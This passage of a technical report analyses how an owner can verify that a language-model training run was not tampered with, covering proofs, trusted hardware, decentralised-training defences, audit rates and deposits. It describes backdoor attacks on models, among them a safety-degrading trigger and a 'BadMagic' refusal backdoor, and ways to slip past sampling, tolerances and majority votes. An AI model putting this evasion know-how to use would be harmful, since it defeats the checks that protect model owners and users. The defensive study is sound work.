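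The total of 2% to 10% excludes the proofs. For a $100 million run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 10,000 very small checks, 600 medium ones and ten full-step proofs, for a total of about $326,000. They estimate that each full-step proof would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000.

At that price, proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. The low overhead therefore depends on leaving most of the run unproved. The estimate is also based on steps of 2,048 tokens, whereas a real training step for such a model typically processes millions.

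If the owner is allowed to see the weights and data, re-running a sampled step takes far less computation than having the trainer prove it. Training a 405-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens takes about 5 × 10^15 operations, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. At 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, that is 12 GPU-seconds, although the model has to be spread across many GPUs to fit in memory. The proof would take about 7,000 GPU-hours, roughly two million times as much. Proofs of sampled steps make sense when secrecy rules out a re-run, or when the owner can't find trustworthy hardware for one.

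### Sampling inside a step

Even a "full-step" proof in this design doesn't check every calculation. Because Freivalds' algorithm fails with floating-point numbers, the auditor picks 4,605 random entries from the result of each matrix multiplication and 500 from the result of the fused attention operation, and the proof recomputes only those. Checking every entry of one large product would take about 5 × 10^13 constraints (the small equations that make up a proof), almost twice the budget for the whole step.

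If a share a of the entries is wrong, the chance of catching at least one with k samples is

1 − (1 − a)^k.

| Share of entries altered | Chance that 4,605 samples include one |
|---|---|
| 1% | all but certain (misses about 1 time in 10^20) |
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 4.5% |

The auditor would need about 30,000 samples to raise the chance of detecting a change to 0.01% of entries from 37% to 95%. Later calculations don't necessarily add mismatches, because if the trainer changes a few values and computes everything else correctly from them, only the changed values are inconsistent with their inputs.

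Direct edits to the weights are an even harder case. The proposal includes the weight update in the step proof, but its estimated constraint budget for a step is too small to check every weight. With AdamW, each weight's update needs a division and a square root, which take about 200 constraints each. For 405 billion weights, that comes to 1.6 × 10^14 constraints, six times the budget, so the auditor could check only a sample.

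The smallest backdoor edit by Liu and colleagues changed 6,144 weights. One of the larger matrices in a 405-billion-parameter model has 872 million weights. If an edit of the same size were enough there, 4,605 samples would have about a 3% chance of catching it, provided the auditor had selected that training step. If the auditor selected 1,000 of the 100,000 steps, the overall chance would be about 0.03%. Liu and colleagues used much smaller models, so a larger model might need a larger edit, but even a very reliable proof helps little when the sample misses the change.

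Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that sampling is unlikely to catch one carefully chosen bad step. Their design is better suited to larger violations. If a trainer secretly used twice the declared amount of data, an auditor would have a 99% chance of detecting it with seven randomly chosen inputs. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used on their largest model made up only 0.00016% of its data. By the same formula, the auditor would need nearly three million inputs for the same chance of detection.

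The design also depends on 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass in native floating-point arithmetic. According to the proposal, nobody has done this even for a transformer with a million parameters. If it is impossible, the protocol would need to be redesigned. The proposal's estimate for a proof of concept is about 36 months. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

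Faulty chips occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error, so an honest trainer could fail any check that requires an exact match. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such faults in a run of this size, which could affect up to 1% of its steps. A dishonest trainer could also blame a deliberate change on the hardware. An owner who finds a mismatch should have the step repeated on several machines before accusing anyone, but this won't reveal whether the original error was an accident.

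### What a protected chip can attest

Some processors have a protected mode, called a *trusted execution environment*, designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading or changing a program while it runs. The chip can produce a signed report about that program, known as an *attestation*:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and publishes a certificate for it.
2. When a program starts in protected mode, the chip computes a fingerprint of the code and its settings.
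3. The owner sends a fresh random number, so that the trainer can't reuse an old report.
4. The chip signs the number, the fingerprint and any values that the program adds, such as the fingerprint of the final weights.
5. The owner checks the signature and compares the program's fingerprint with the expected one.

The attestation report shows that a genuine chip loaded a particular program, but not that the program is free of mistakes or received the right data. To link the report to the training run, the program has to check the dataset and starting weights against the owner's commitments, perform the training, and include the final weights' fingerprint in the report. If every chip in the run works this way, the reports cover every step, which removes the risk of spot checks missing a tampered step and avoids the thousandfold computational overhead of cryptographic proofs.

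Most of the computing overhead comes from encrypting and authenticating data when it leaves protected memory. The overhead is small when a chip does a lot of arithmetic on data it already holds, and larger when many chips constantly exchange gradients. Every chip in the run also needs to support this protection, because an unprotected chip could change the numbers it passes on.

Using trusted hardware only for the checks reduces these demands. Jin and colleagues do this by re-running sampled blocks of training in protected memory. The network cards in the 2026 proposal do even less, since they only fingerprint messages. But Nvidia's BlueField-3 card can fingerprint only about 10 GB per second in software, while a 400-gigabit link carries up to 50 GB per second. The cards also have no access to traffic between GPUs inside one machine, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that Nvidia's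 current protected mode lacks both the interface and the speed to fingerprint that traffic continuously.

### Trusting the manufacturer

With attestation, the owner no longer has to trust the trainer's account of what it ran, but must trust the manufacturer's design, low-level software and handling of the signing keys. Anyone who obtains a valid key can sign a report for a run that never took place in protected mode. The signature would be valid, so the owner would have no mismatch to investigate.

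The trainer also has physical possession of the machine, which gives it more ways to attack the hardware than a remote attacker has. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in protected processors, including software flaws, secrets that leak through timing or power use, and vulnerabilities that require physical access to exploit. Manufacturers can fix some of these with updates, though flaws in the chip's physical design are harder to repair. They can also withdraw certificates for vulnerable versions, so the owner should check that the reported version is current.

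Whether this exchange is acceptable depends on who the owner fears. A small company may reasonably trust a major chipmaker more than an unknown provider with a few rented servers, but a government checking a rival's training run may not trust the chipmaker, especially if it is based in the rival's country. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips designed specifically for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install, and an open design acceptable to several countries could take longer.

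*Training Witnesses* avoids the need for special chips by running the signing program as ordinary software, with its code disguised so that the trainer can't easily extract the key. With a 2-billion-parameter model, training took at most 1.19 times as long as normal and used at most 1.11 times the memory. The system's security assumes that the trainer cannot copy, change or imitate the disguised program, even though it runs on the trainer's own machine. This is a stronger assumption than trusting a well-protected chip. The paper also describes a version that uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine instead, but the overhead was measured on the disguised version, which is faster.

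To save time, the system doesn't fingerprint all the weights at every step. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of vectors and fingerprints the much smaller result. Changing very few weights always changes this result. If each row has 1,000 weights and the system uses ten vectors, a change that leaves the result intact has to alter at least 11 weights in every row it affects. This rules out the sparsest edits between recorded steps, but a trainer who knows the vectors could look for a backdoor that leaves the result intact. Replaying only randomly chosen steps can also miss a step that was tampered with.

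An owner using protected chips can also re-run a few attested steps on hardware from another manufacturer, provided the arithmetic matches exactly. A flaw in the protected chips would then not be enough to hide an alteration in one of the re-run steps. The owner would still depend on the attestation for the other steps.

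## Training shared among many untrusted participants

All the checks so far assume that one provider carries out the whole run. When dozens or hundreds of participants share the run, the verifier has to check many *contributions*, each of which is the work one participant does in one round.

### Dividing the work by data or by layers

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that divided the work by data. Every participant held the whole 72-billion-parameter model, which required at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. In each round, a participant trained its copy for 30 steps on data assigned to it, then published an update, which was the difference between its weights before and after those steps. Everyone downloaded a selection of these updates, averaged them and applied the average, so all copies were identical again before the next round.

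*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis Research, a company that develops software for shared training, trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model Pluralis-8B on 330 contributed machines, most of which had consumer GPUs. Pluralis divided the model's layers into a pipeline of seven stages, and each machine held only one stage. The first stage turns a piece of text into intermediate values, called activations, and each later stage processes them further. The last stage measures the error, and gradients then travel back through the stages so that each machine can update its own layers. Several machines hold copies of each stage and work on different text. Coordinating computers carry the values from one stage to the next.

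When participants split the training data, each can change any weight in the model but has to publish the result as an update. In a pipeline, a participant can change only its own layers, but its activations feed directly into other participants' layers.

### What the verifier needs for a re-run

To re-run one contribution to Covenant-72B, a verifier would need the shared weights at the start of the round, the participant's data in order, and the update it published. It would also need some private state, because participants don't send their whole update. They send the largest 64 of every 4,096 values, in compressed form, and carry the rest over to the next round:

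sent = compress(0.95 · e + Δ)

new e = 0.95 · e + Δ − sent

Here Δ is the change made by the 30 training steps and e is what was left over from earlier rounds. If the participant could rewrite e between rounds, it could add anything to its next update, and the 30 steps would still re-run correctly. The participant therefore has to commit to e and the optimiser's two running averages at the end of each round, which is three numbers for each of the 72 billion weights. Rounding matters too, because a tiny difference can change which values count as the largest 64. Averaging the updates is easy to check, since anyone can download them and repeat the sum.

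In a pipeline, the verifier repeats only one stage. It needs the weights and optimiser state of the machine that ran the stage, the values that machine received from neighbouring stages, and the values it sent on. In Pluralis-8B, the coordinating computers already keep each stage's input activations until the gradients come back, so they could commit to them with little overhead.

The verifier also has to check how a stage's weights were produced, because a participant that has edited its layers will send on the correct output of the edited layers, and that output will pass a re-run. Checking the weights means repeating everything the machine processed since its last committed checkpoint. The verifier needs that particular machine's weights, because copies of the same stage differ. In Pluralis-8B, each copy updates itself from its own gradients, and every 20 steps the copies average 5% of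 their weights, so any given weight is averaged only once in 400 steps. Machines also merge whatever requests are waiting into one batch, which can change the rounding, so an exact re-run would need a record of which requests were batched together.

An altered batch leaves a mismatch only at the first and last stages of the pipeline, where the text and labels enter. Pluralis ran both stages itself.

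### Backdoors planted by one participant

A participant who holds only a middle stage of the model, and so sees neither the text nor the answers, can still plant a backdoor. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, split a language model with 1 billion parameters into four parts and gave a dishonest participant one of the middle ones. The group was fine-tuning the model on financial questions. With the trigger in a harmful request, the share of answers that a safety classifier accepted as aligned fell from 80% to 6%. The model's error on the financial task barely changed, so the other participants would have had little reason to suspect anything. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked in 60% of cases. The experiment covers only one small model and one way of splitting it.

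A backdoor can also spread between participants who each hold a full copy of the model. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, simulated 16 organisations that fine-tune a shared model on private data without a central server. Each trains a small LoRA adapter, sends it to three neighbours and averages it with the adapters it receives. One dishonest participant trained its adapter to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic". After 24 rounds, its neighbours' models refused 48% to 63% of such requests on average, depending on the model and dataset, although none of the neighbours had trained on a doctored example. In one setting, the worst-affected honest participant's model refused 78%. The refusal rate in that setting stayed near normal for about ten rounds before rising sharply, so early tests would have missed the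 backdoor.

### Averaging rules that discard outliers

The oldest defence is to change how participants combine their updates. Suppose nine honest participants propose changes to one weight that are evenly spread between 0.8 and 1.2, with an average of 1. If a saboteur then proposes −50, the average drops to −4.1 and the weight moves a long way in the wrong direction. The median is 0.975, so using it instead of the average makes the sabotage almost harmless.

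Now suppose the tenth participant proposes 0.8. This is within the honest range, so no rule can single it out by its size, and the plain average moves to 0.98. The shift is small, but the participant can repeat it every round. Honest training corrects the shift only if the shift makes the model worse on honest data, and a backdoor has almost no effect on how the model performs on that data.

Published rules apply the same idea to whole updates. Krum keeps the update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. Bulyan repeats this selection, then averages the middle values for each weight. Covenant-72B rescales updates relative to their median size so that no participant can dominate the average with a very large one. Rescaling limits how far a participant can move the model in one round, but it doesn't limit the direction.

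*OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a careful attacker can achieve within such limits. A simulated participant tried to turn one correct prediction into a wrong one with an update that would still pass the check. The study tuned the attack to each check and tested it at seven strengths. The table gives the highest success rate for a small image classifier (LeNet) and two language models.

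| Check on the update | LeNet | BERT-Base | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 35% |
| Limit on its overall size | 90.5% | 33.5% | 7% |
| Limit on its largest single change | 99.5% | 37.5% | 32% |
| Re-run with OPFL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Limits on size stopped many of the attacks on the language models but few of those on LeNet. Su and colleagues tested simplified versions of the competing checks. Changing one prediction is also easier than planting a reusable trigger, so the rates don't carry over directly to backdoors.

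Rules that reject unusual updates also reject honest ones, especially when participants have different kinds of data. Biswas and colleagues adapted AlignIns, which compares the direction and signs of updates, to their network of 16. It rejected 34% to 37% of honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. Its default threshold is one standard deviation from the median, and the most distant update is always at least that far away. The rule therefore rejects at least one update in almost every round, even when nobody is cheating.

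### SENTINEL

Averaging rules can't protect the values that pass between pipeline stages, because each stage processes them in turn and there is nothing to average. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted verifiers between the stages to monitor these values. A verifier keeps a running average of the activations that a stage normally produces:

m(t) = 0.9 · m(t−1) + 0.1 · (average over the stage's machines at step t)

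It does the same for the gradients sent back. When a machine sends new values, the verifier measures their distance from the running average in four ways, including the share of values with the opposite sign. It flags the machine if any distance falls well outside the recent range, and adjusts the limits to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.

Bad values from an early stage make later, honest stages look abnormal too, so a verifier that flags a machine alerts the verifiers downstream to ignore the effects. A very large deviation leads to an immediate ban. Otherwise, a machine is banned after five violations, and 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation. To learn what is normal, the method needs a period with only honest machines, which lasted 1,000 steps in the main experiments.

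In those experiments, 128 machines, a quarter of them dishonest, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Without an attack, the model's final error (validation loss) was 3.82.

| What the dishonest machines sent | Attackers found | Final error without SENTINEL | Final error with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros as activations | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Activations with added noise | 92% | 3.89 | 3.83 |
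| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Gradients with all signs reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

SENTINEL found the attacks that would have ruined the model and missed some that did little damage. Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, attackers who stay within the tolerance can shift the end point of training only by an amount proportional to that tolerance. In their largest test, which trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 176 machines, SENTINEL found 69% of the attackers, and the final error was 3.71, compared with 3.67 for a run without attackers.

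This is a good trade-off for protecting against sabotage, but it offers little reassurance about backdoors. A backdoored model may lie well within the region the theorem allows, and the verifiers monitor only values from ordinary training text. Dolatabadi and colleagues designed SENTINEL to protect against disruption, and they list backdoors among the remaining threats.

They reject random re-runs because some attacks ruin training within a few steps, and they reject full duplication because it halves the training speed. The first objection is weaker for an owner worried about backdoors, who can still refuse the model if a late check finds an altered contribution.

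### CHORUS

Biswas and colleagues propose CHORUS, a defence against backdoors. Each participant tests the adapters it receives before averaging them, using its own adapter for comparison.

In one test, the receiver of an adapter writes 30 prompts, each with three worked examples and a question. One example pairs a random word, such as "Placid", with a refusal, and the question contains the same word. An adapter with a refusal backdoor copies the refusal much more readily than a clean one, even though "Placid" isn't its trigger. If the adapter refuses more than 25% of the prompts, the receiver votes against it, and a majority of its receivers decides.

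The other test looks for a memorised refusal. The receivers replace the refusal in the example with a helpful answer, collect phrases that the adapter keeps producing anyway, and share them. Each receiver then measures how much more likely a phrase becomes when the prompt includes it as an example. For a clean adapter, the example makes a big difference. An adapter that has memorised the phrase already finds it likely, so the example changes almost nothing. The receiver computes

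ratio = (gain for the received adapter) / (gain for its own adapter)

and rejects the adapter if the ratio is below 0.1 for any phrase. In the runs with 16 participants, the attackers' ratios never exceeded 0.024 and honest ones never fell below 0.110.

Each test used alone missed some of the attacker's adapters in the main setting (about 10% for one and 8% for the other), but together they missed none in any of the four settings. The average attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours fell from 48–63% to at most 2.2%, roughly the rate at which a clean model refuses such requests. CHORUS rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. It made each run take three to four times as long, mostly because of the search for phrases.

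An attacker who knew the random words and trained against the first test could lower the score on that test later in the run. By round 15, the three receivers measured refusal rates of 0% to 17%, all below the threshold, but the adapter still failed the second test. Biswas and colleagues didn't try an attacker who trained against the second test.

CHORUS checks every update rather than a sample, but it could still miss a backdoor of a kind that its tests don't cover. Both tests look for refusals, and the second depends on a fixed phrase. The backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted instead makes the model comply with requests that it should refuse.

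### OPFL

A re-run doesn't depend on what the backdoor does, but it needs the participant's data, which a hospital or bank may not be allowed to share. OPFL, the method of Su and colleagues, gets around this with *secure multi-party computation*. The participant splits its data into pieces that are meaningless on their own and gives one to each member of a committee. The members compute the training step together without any of them seeing the data. OPFL is meant for federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and a server combines the results:

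1. Each participant commits to its training data before the run.
2. In every round, it commits to its gradient and sends it to the committee in pieces.
3. The committee checks each gradient against its commitment, then draws some of them at random.
4. For those, the participant also sends the committed data in pieces, and the committee repeats the step.
5. The server receives only gradients that have passed.

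The joint computation rounds differently from a GPU, so the committee accepts small differences, with percentile limits similar to OVIG's. Limits set from 100 honest steps caused no false rejections in the tests. OPFL detected every attempt to reuse old gradients, to reverse or enlarge gradients, or to train on labels other than the committed ones. These detection tests assumed that the committee had drawn the altered step, so they measure how often it recognises an altered step that it checks, not the overall chance of detection.

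Repeating every step in this way is very slow. For a LeNet run with five participants and 1,000 rounds, Su and colleagues estimate that checking and combining every gradient would take about 1,920 seconds, compared with 19 seconds at an audit rate of 1%. Both estimates exclude communication time, and the network had only about 62,000 parameters. The largest model in the attack tests had 0.6 billion parameters, but the participants trained only small adapters in its last two layers.

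Like any re-run, OPFL doesn't detect doctored examples that were in the committed data from the start, and in federated learning only the participant knows what that data should contain. If the owner assigns the data, as in Covenant-72B, the verifier can detect doctored examples by comparing each batch with the owner's dataset.

### Sampling contributions

Consider a run with 64 participants and 10,000 rounds, which makes 640,000 contributions. The verifier re-runs 1% of them, drawn at random after the participants have committed to their records, and recognises any altered one. If one participant altered 100 of its contributions, the sampling formula gives a detection probability of

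1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to re-run about 3% of the contributions, or 18,900.

Auditing a run of this size takes a modest amount of compute. The 6,400 re-runs in a 1% audit amount to 64% of the work that one participant does over the whole run, so a single verifier with the same hardware could keep up. A 3% audit would need two verifiers. As with a single trainer, though, a participant may need far fewer than 100 alterations to plant a backdoor. Averaging weakens each alteration, since one update among 64 has a 64th of the effect, but no experiment described here has measured how many alterations a backdoor in such a run would need.

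### New names and groups acting together

If a participant splits its 100 alterations evenly among ten names, the verifier still has a 63% chance of finding at least one alteration, as long as every contribution is equally likely to be checked, whoever made it. But the chance of catching any particular name falls to 9.6%. Expelling one name leaves the other nine in the run, and the expelled name's earlier contributions remain in the weights. The same arithmetic applies to ten accomplices who make ten alterations each.

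A participant can also escape a bad record by rejoining under a new name. SENTINEL bans a machine after five violations, so a participant with four could leave and return with none. How easily it can return depends on the network. Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants for machine-learning work. Bittensor's white paper, as quoted in *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), describes participants as able to take part anonymously. Pluralis required accounts, and its operators could bar a machine or a whole identity, but a ban works only if a second account is hard to get.

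Several dishonest participants can defeat checks that rely on a majority. Suppose four of the 16 participants in CHORUS are dishonest and placed at random in the network. Each dishonest participant then has about an 8% chance that two of its three neighbours are accomplices, who can outvote the third, honest neighbour. The test for memorised phrases still protects the honest neighbour, because that neighbour reaches its own verdict.

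SENTINEL assumes that fewer than half of the machines in every stage are dishonest. For p stages with d machines each, assigned at random, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that this holds with probability at least 1 − ε if the number of dishonest machines is at most

dp/2 − p · √((d/2) · ln(p/ε)).

With seven stages of 100 machines, the formula allows up to 223 of the 700 to be dishonest at 99% confidence. For the main experiment's 16 stages of eight machines, it gives a negative number, so it provides no guarantee. If 32 of those 128 machines were dishonest and assigned at random, the chance that at least one stage had four or more would be above 80%. The experiment avoided this by putting exactly two dishonest machines in each stage. Detection still worked when as many as 60% of the attackers acted at once, but false alarms rose sharply beyond that.

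### What public runs check

The checks in the public runs of 2025 and 2026 mostly test whether participants do useful work. Templar, the project behind Covenant-72B, scores participants with a system called Gauntlet. A validator applies a participant's update to the model and measures how much the error falls on two small batches of text, one assigned to the participant and one not. If the update helps more on the unassigned text, the participant gets a negative score, because it may have copied someone else's work. Faster checks test whether participants respond and whether their copies of the model match the shared one.

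Gauntlet scores only some participants in each round. In an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), validators compared five participants per round and averaged the updates of the 15 highest-rated. This scoring exposes idle, faulty and copied work, but an update that carries a backdoor can reduce the error on ordinary text as much as an honest one. Validators could not have re-run the contributions to that earlier run, because participants chose how much text to process, so there was no declared computation to repeat.

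In a 2025 run by Prime Intellect, a company that organises shared training, untrusted machines generated the answers from which a model learned by reinforcement learning. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how these machines commit to their computations with a method called TOPLOC. A verifier can then check the computations up to 100 times faster than the machines performed them, and can also check a random sample. The checks are meant to confirm that the machines ran the model faithfully, but they should also make it harder to submit doctored answers produced some other way.

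Only approved participants could join Prime Intellect's earlier INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience, according to Lidin and colleagues. This makes false names much harder to use, but an approved participant can still be dishonest or have its machines hacked.

Pluralis let anyone apply but checked each machine's memory, connection and software on entry. Avraham and colleagues say the software check is meant to keep out altered programs that could corrupt gradients or poison the model. But participants control their own machines, so they could present the original program and run another unless protected hardware backs up the check. During the run, a monitor confirmed that machines were serving their assigned stages and that only authorised ones reported training results. Neither check shows that a machine's weights came from honest training.

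Gensyn's Verde narrows a dispute between servers to a single operation. It would expose a backdoor in any contribution that an honest server repeats, but it requires exactly repeatable arithmetic. The consumer GPUs in Pluralis-8B group their work differently from one moment to the next, so they would not meet this requirement without changes to the system.

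## Choosing an audit rate and acting on the result

An owner orders a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps. The trainer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, which divides the run into 100 intervals. The trainer commits to all the checkpoints before a random draw picks the intervals that a verifier will re-run. The owner must decide how many intervals to draw and how to act on the verifier's findings.

### How many intervals to re-run

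Suppose that the verifier recognises every altered interval it re-runs, and that the trainer altered at least five. The chance that 45 draws miss all five is at most

55/100 × 54/99 × 53/98 × 52/97 × 51/96 ≈ 4.6%,

so 45 re-runs are enough for 95% detection. With 44, the detection probability is 94.9%. If the trainer may have altered only one interval, the owner needs 95 re-runs.

Assuming five is optimistic, because a trainer can group its poisoned batches together or edit the weights once. The table shows what each assumption requires. Its last column gives the chance of failing an honest run if the verifier wrongly rejects 0.1% of honest intervals.

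| Altered intervals | Re-runs for 95% detection | Chance of failing an honest run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 78 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 63 | 6.1% |
| 5 | 45 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 25 | 2.5% |

For 45 re-runs, the last column is 1 − 0.999^45, which assumes that false rejections are independent. If they come from a tolerance that doesn't suit the dataset, most honest runs will pass and a few will fail in many places at once.

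An owner also needs to check many intervals of honest training to know that the false-rejection rate is as low as 0.1%. If 1,000 honest intervals produce no false rejections, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and 45 checks at that rate would reject 13% of honest runs. Exactly repeatable arithmetic avoids this problem, except when hardware faults occur.

The 45 re-runs use 45% of the original computation with one verifier, and 225% with a committee of five. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm a backdoor could do. Let p be the chance that the trainer tampered, H the cost of that harm, and C the cost of re-running everything. If the trainer altered one interval, each extra re-run costs C/100 and prevents an expected loss of pH/100. Both amounts are the same for every re-run, so the owner should check the whole run if pH is greater than C and none of it otherwise.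 At p = 1%, a full check is worthwhile if H is more than 100 times C. Stopping partway makes sense when tampering would affect several intervals, because the first re-runs then add more to the detection probability than later ones. It can also make sense if the prospect of a check deters the trainer.

### What a clean result says about the trainer

If all 45 intervals match, Bayes' rule turns the owner's earlier suspicion into an updated one:

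chance of tampering after a clean audit = p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)·h).

Here m is the chance that a tampered run passes and h the chance that an honest run passes. With a prior chance of 1% and five altered intervals, this gives

0.01 × 0.046 / (0.01 × 0.046 + 0.99 × 0.956) ≈ 0.0005,

or about 0.05%. The next table keeps the 45 re-runs and varies the other two assumptions.

| Altered intervals, if the trainer tampered | Prior 0.1% | Prior 1% | Prior 10% |
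|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058% | 0.58% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 0.031% | 0.32% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.53% |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 0.002% | 0.02% |

Nobody has good data on how often trainers plant backdoors, so any prior is a guess, but the strength of the audit evidence doesn't depend on the prior. A clean audit divides the odds of tampering by about 21 if the trainer would have altered five intervals, but by only 1.7 if it would have altered one. A trainer who knows the audit rate will alter only one interval if that is enough, so the first row, which covers one altered interval, is the relevant one for a capable opponent.

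An owner who is unsure how many intervals tampering would affect can combine the rows. Suppose the prior probability of tampering is 1%, and tampering is equally likely to affect one interval or five. After a clean audit, the probability of tampering is about 0.3%, and 92% of that comes from the single-interval case. Re-running more intervals is then more useful than lowering the estimate of the prior.

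Imperfect recognition also limits what the owner can conclude from a clean audit. If there is a 10% chance that the comparison test cannot detect the trainer's method, a clean audit lowers the 1% prior to 0.15% instead of 0.05%, even with five altered intervals. The possibility of a corrupt committee has a similar effect.

### Deposits

Many verification schemes make the trainer put down a deposit, which it loses if a check fails. The aim is to make cheating unprofitable even when the verifier checks only a small part of the run. Su and colleagues derive the size of the deposit for OVIG by comparing the expected earnings of an honest and a dishonest trainer.

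Let R be the payment for the job, L the deposit at stake, and η the chance that the audit fails an honest run. An honest trainer spends C_train on computing and expects to earn

(1 − η)·R − C_train − η·L.

A dishonest trainer spends C_dev. If it escapes detection, it also gains V, the private value of what it did, such as the price someone will pay for a backdoor. With detection probability p_det, it expects

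(1 − p_det)·(R + V) − C_dev − p_det·L.

Honesty pays better when the first amount is larger than the second. Collecting the terms in R and L gives

(p_det − η)·(R + L) > (C_train − C_dev) + (1 − p_det)·V.

The right-hand side is the computing cost saved by cheating plus the expected value of the backdoor. The required deposit is therefore

L > [(C_train − C_dev) + (1 − p_det)·V] / (p_det − η) − R.

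A larger deposit can't deter cheating if a dishonest run is no more likely to fail the audit than an honest one, because p_det − η is then zero or negative. This can happen at low audit rates. When the trainer alters one interval, p_det equals the audit rate, so auditing 0.5% of the intervals wouldn't deter cheating if 0.5% of honest runs also failed.

*SEDULity* (2025), a scheme that rewards blockchain participants for training models, also compares what trainers earn per unit of time for different shares of honest work. It uses time because a trainer who skips part of the work finishes sooner and can start another job. This comparison is relevant to trainers who want to save effort, but a trainer planting a backdoor may do nearly all the declared work without saving any effort.

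### What the published deposits assume

The first four columns of the table give Su and colleagues' estimates for their million-step run, with five verifiers, intervals of 2,000 steps and a rented RTX 4090 GPU. The last column applies their formula to a backdoor worth $1 million. It assumes one altered interval, no saving on computing and their η of 0.5%, and does not subtract the payment for the job.

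| Audit rate | Extra computation | Committee's cost | Published deposit | Deposit for a $1 million backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | $1.24 | $2,436 | $198 million |
| 5% | 14.3% | $6.20 | $493 | $21.1 million |
| 10% | 28.4% | $12.40 | $256 | $9.5 million |
| 15% | 42.4% | $18.60 | $181 | $5.9 million |

They consider 5% or 10% practical for this job. By the same accounting, verifying with recorded rounding decisions added 4.75 times as much computation and needed more than 1,000 times as much storage. The computing estimates leave out the computation needed to set the tolerance. The run also used an optimiser that stores no running averages, which kept its checkpoints small.

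The 14.3% estimate looks optimistic. Five verifiers who each repeat 5% of the steps do 25% of the run's work in total, so the estimate implies that re-running a step takes only a little over half as long as running it originally. An owner whose verifiers work at the trainer's speed should plan for at least 25%.

Each published deposit equals the committee's cost plus about $24.34 divided by the audit rate. At a 5% audit rate, for example, the committee's cost is $6.20 and the deposit is $6.20 + $24.34 / 0.05, or about $493. The $24.34 appears to be roughly the computing cost of the whole run, which is the most a trainer could save by skipping it. In the formula, a backdoor of value V would add about 19V to the deposit at a 5% audit rate and 99V at 1%, but the published figures leave no room for this term, which implies that V is zero. They also seem to omit the allowance for false rejections,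 which would double the saved-work part of the deposit at a 1% audit rate.

A deposit of $493 may therefore deter a trainer who wants to save $24 of computing, but that doesn't mean it would deter one who wants to plant a backdoor. At a 5% detection probability, the deposit must be about 21 times the backdoor's value. Even without the allowance for false rejections, a $1 million backdoor would require a $19 million deposit.

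An honest trainer is unlikely to accept such terms. A 0.5% risk of wrongly losing $21.1 million is an expected loss of about $106,000, so the owner would have to pay at least that much for a job that uses about $24 of computing. The trainer would also have to tie up the deposit until the audit ended.

Raising the detection probability is usually a better way to reduce the required deposit. In the audit with 100 intervals, 45 re-runs and a 4.4% risk of failing an honest run, a backdoor worth $1 million requires a deposit of about $1.35 million if the trainer alters one interval, but only about $51,000 if it has to alter five.

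A separate procedure for disputes can also protect honest trainers. *EigenAI* (2026) describes one for checking the answers of finished models. A few randomly chosen verifiers carry out light audits that can't cost anyone a deposit. In a formal challenge, a larger committee repeats the computation in protected hardware, and the operator loses its deposit only if a large majority, such as two thirds, finds a mismatch. The deposit goes to the challenger and the verifiers, which gives them a reason to look for cheating but also to accuse an honest operator, so the scheme still needs a committee that the owner can trust.

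### Trainers who don't care about the money

The deposit formula assumes that every participant tries to maximise its expected profit, as Su and colleagues state explicitly. An intelligence agency that wants access to a hospital's or a bank's model may not fit this assumption. At a 5% audit rate, altering one interval succeeds 95% of the time and costs an average of about $25 in lost deposit per attempt. Even a deposit of millions of dollars might be acceptable to a government.

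If one of the trainer's employees or an intruder on its machines adds the backdoor, the trainer loses the deposit. That gives the trainer a reason to improve its security but doesn't directly affect the attacker. A trainer that is about to go out of business, or that can return under a new name, has less to lose than the formula suggests.

Against opponents like these, the owner should estimate the risk from the detection probability alone, ignoring the deposit. The deposit can still discourage ordinary corner-cutting and pay for re-runs after a failed check.

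### When an interval fails

A failed interval is weaker evidence than it may seem. With a 1% prior, five altered intervals and a 4.4% risk of failing an honest run, the chance that a trainer who failed the audit really tampered is

0.01 × 0.954 / (0.01 × 0.954 + 0.99 × 0.044) ≈ 18%.

If at least two of the 45 intervals fail, the chance rises to about 89%, because two independent false rejections in one run are rare. An owner who sees a single failure should therefore investigate before accusing anyone. In the meantime, the owner should withhold payment, keep all records and not use the model.

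A checkpoint that the trainer can't produce should count as a failed interval. Otherwise, a dishonest trainer could claim to have lost exactly the checkpoints that would expose it.

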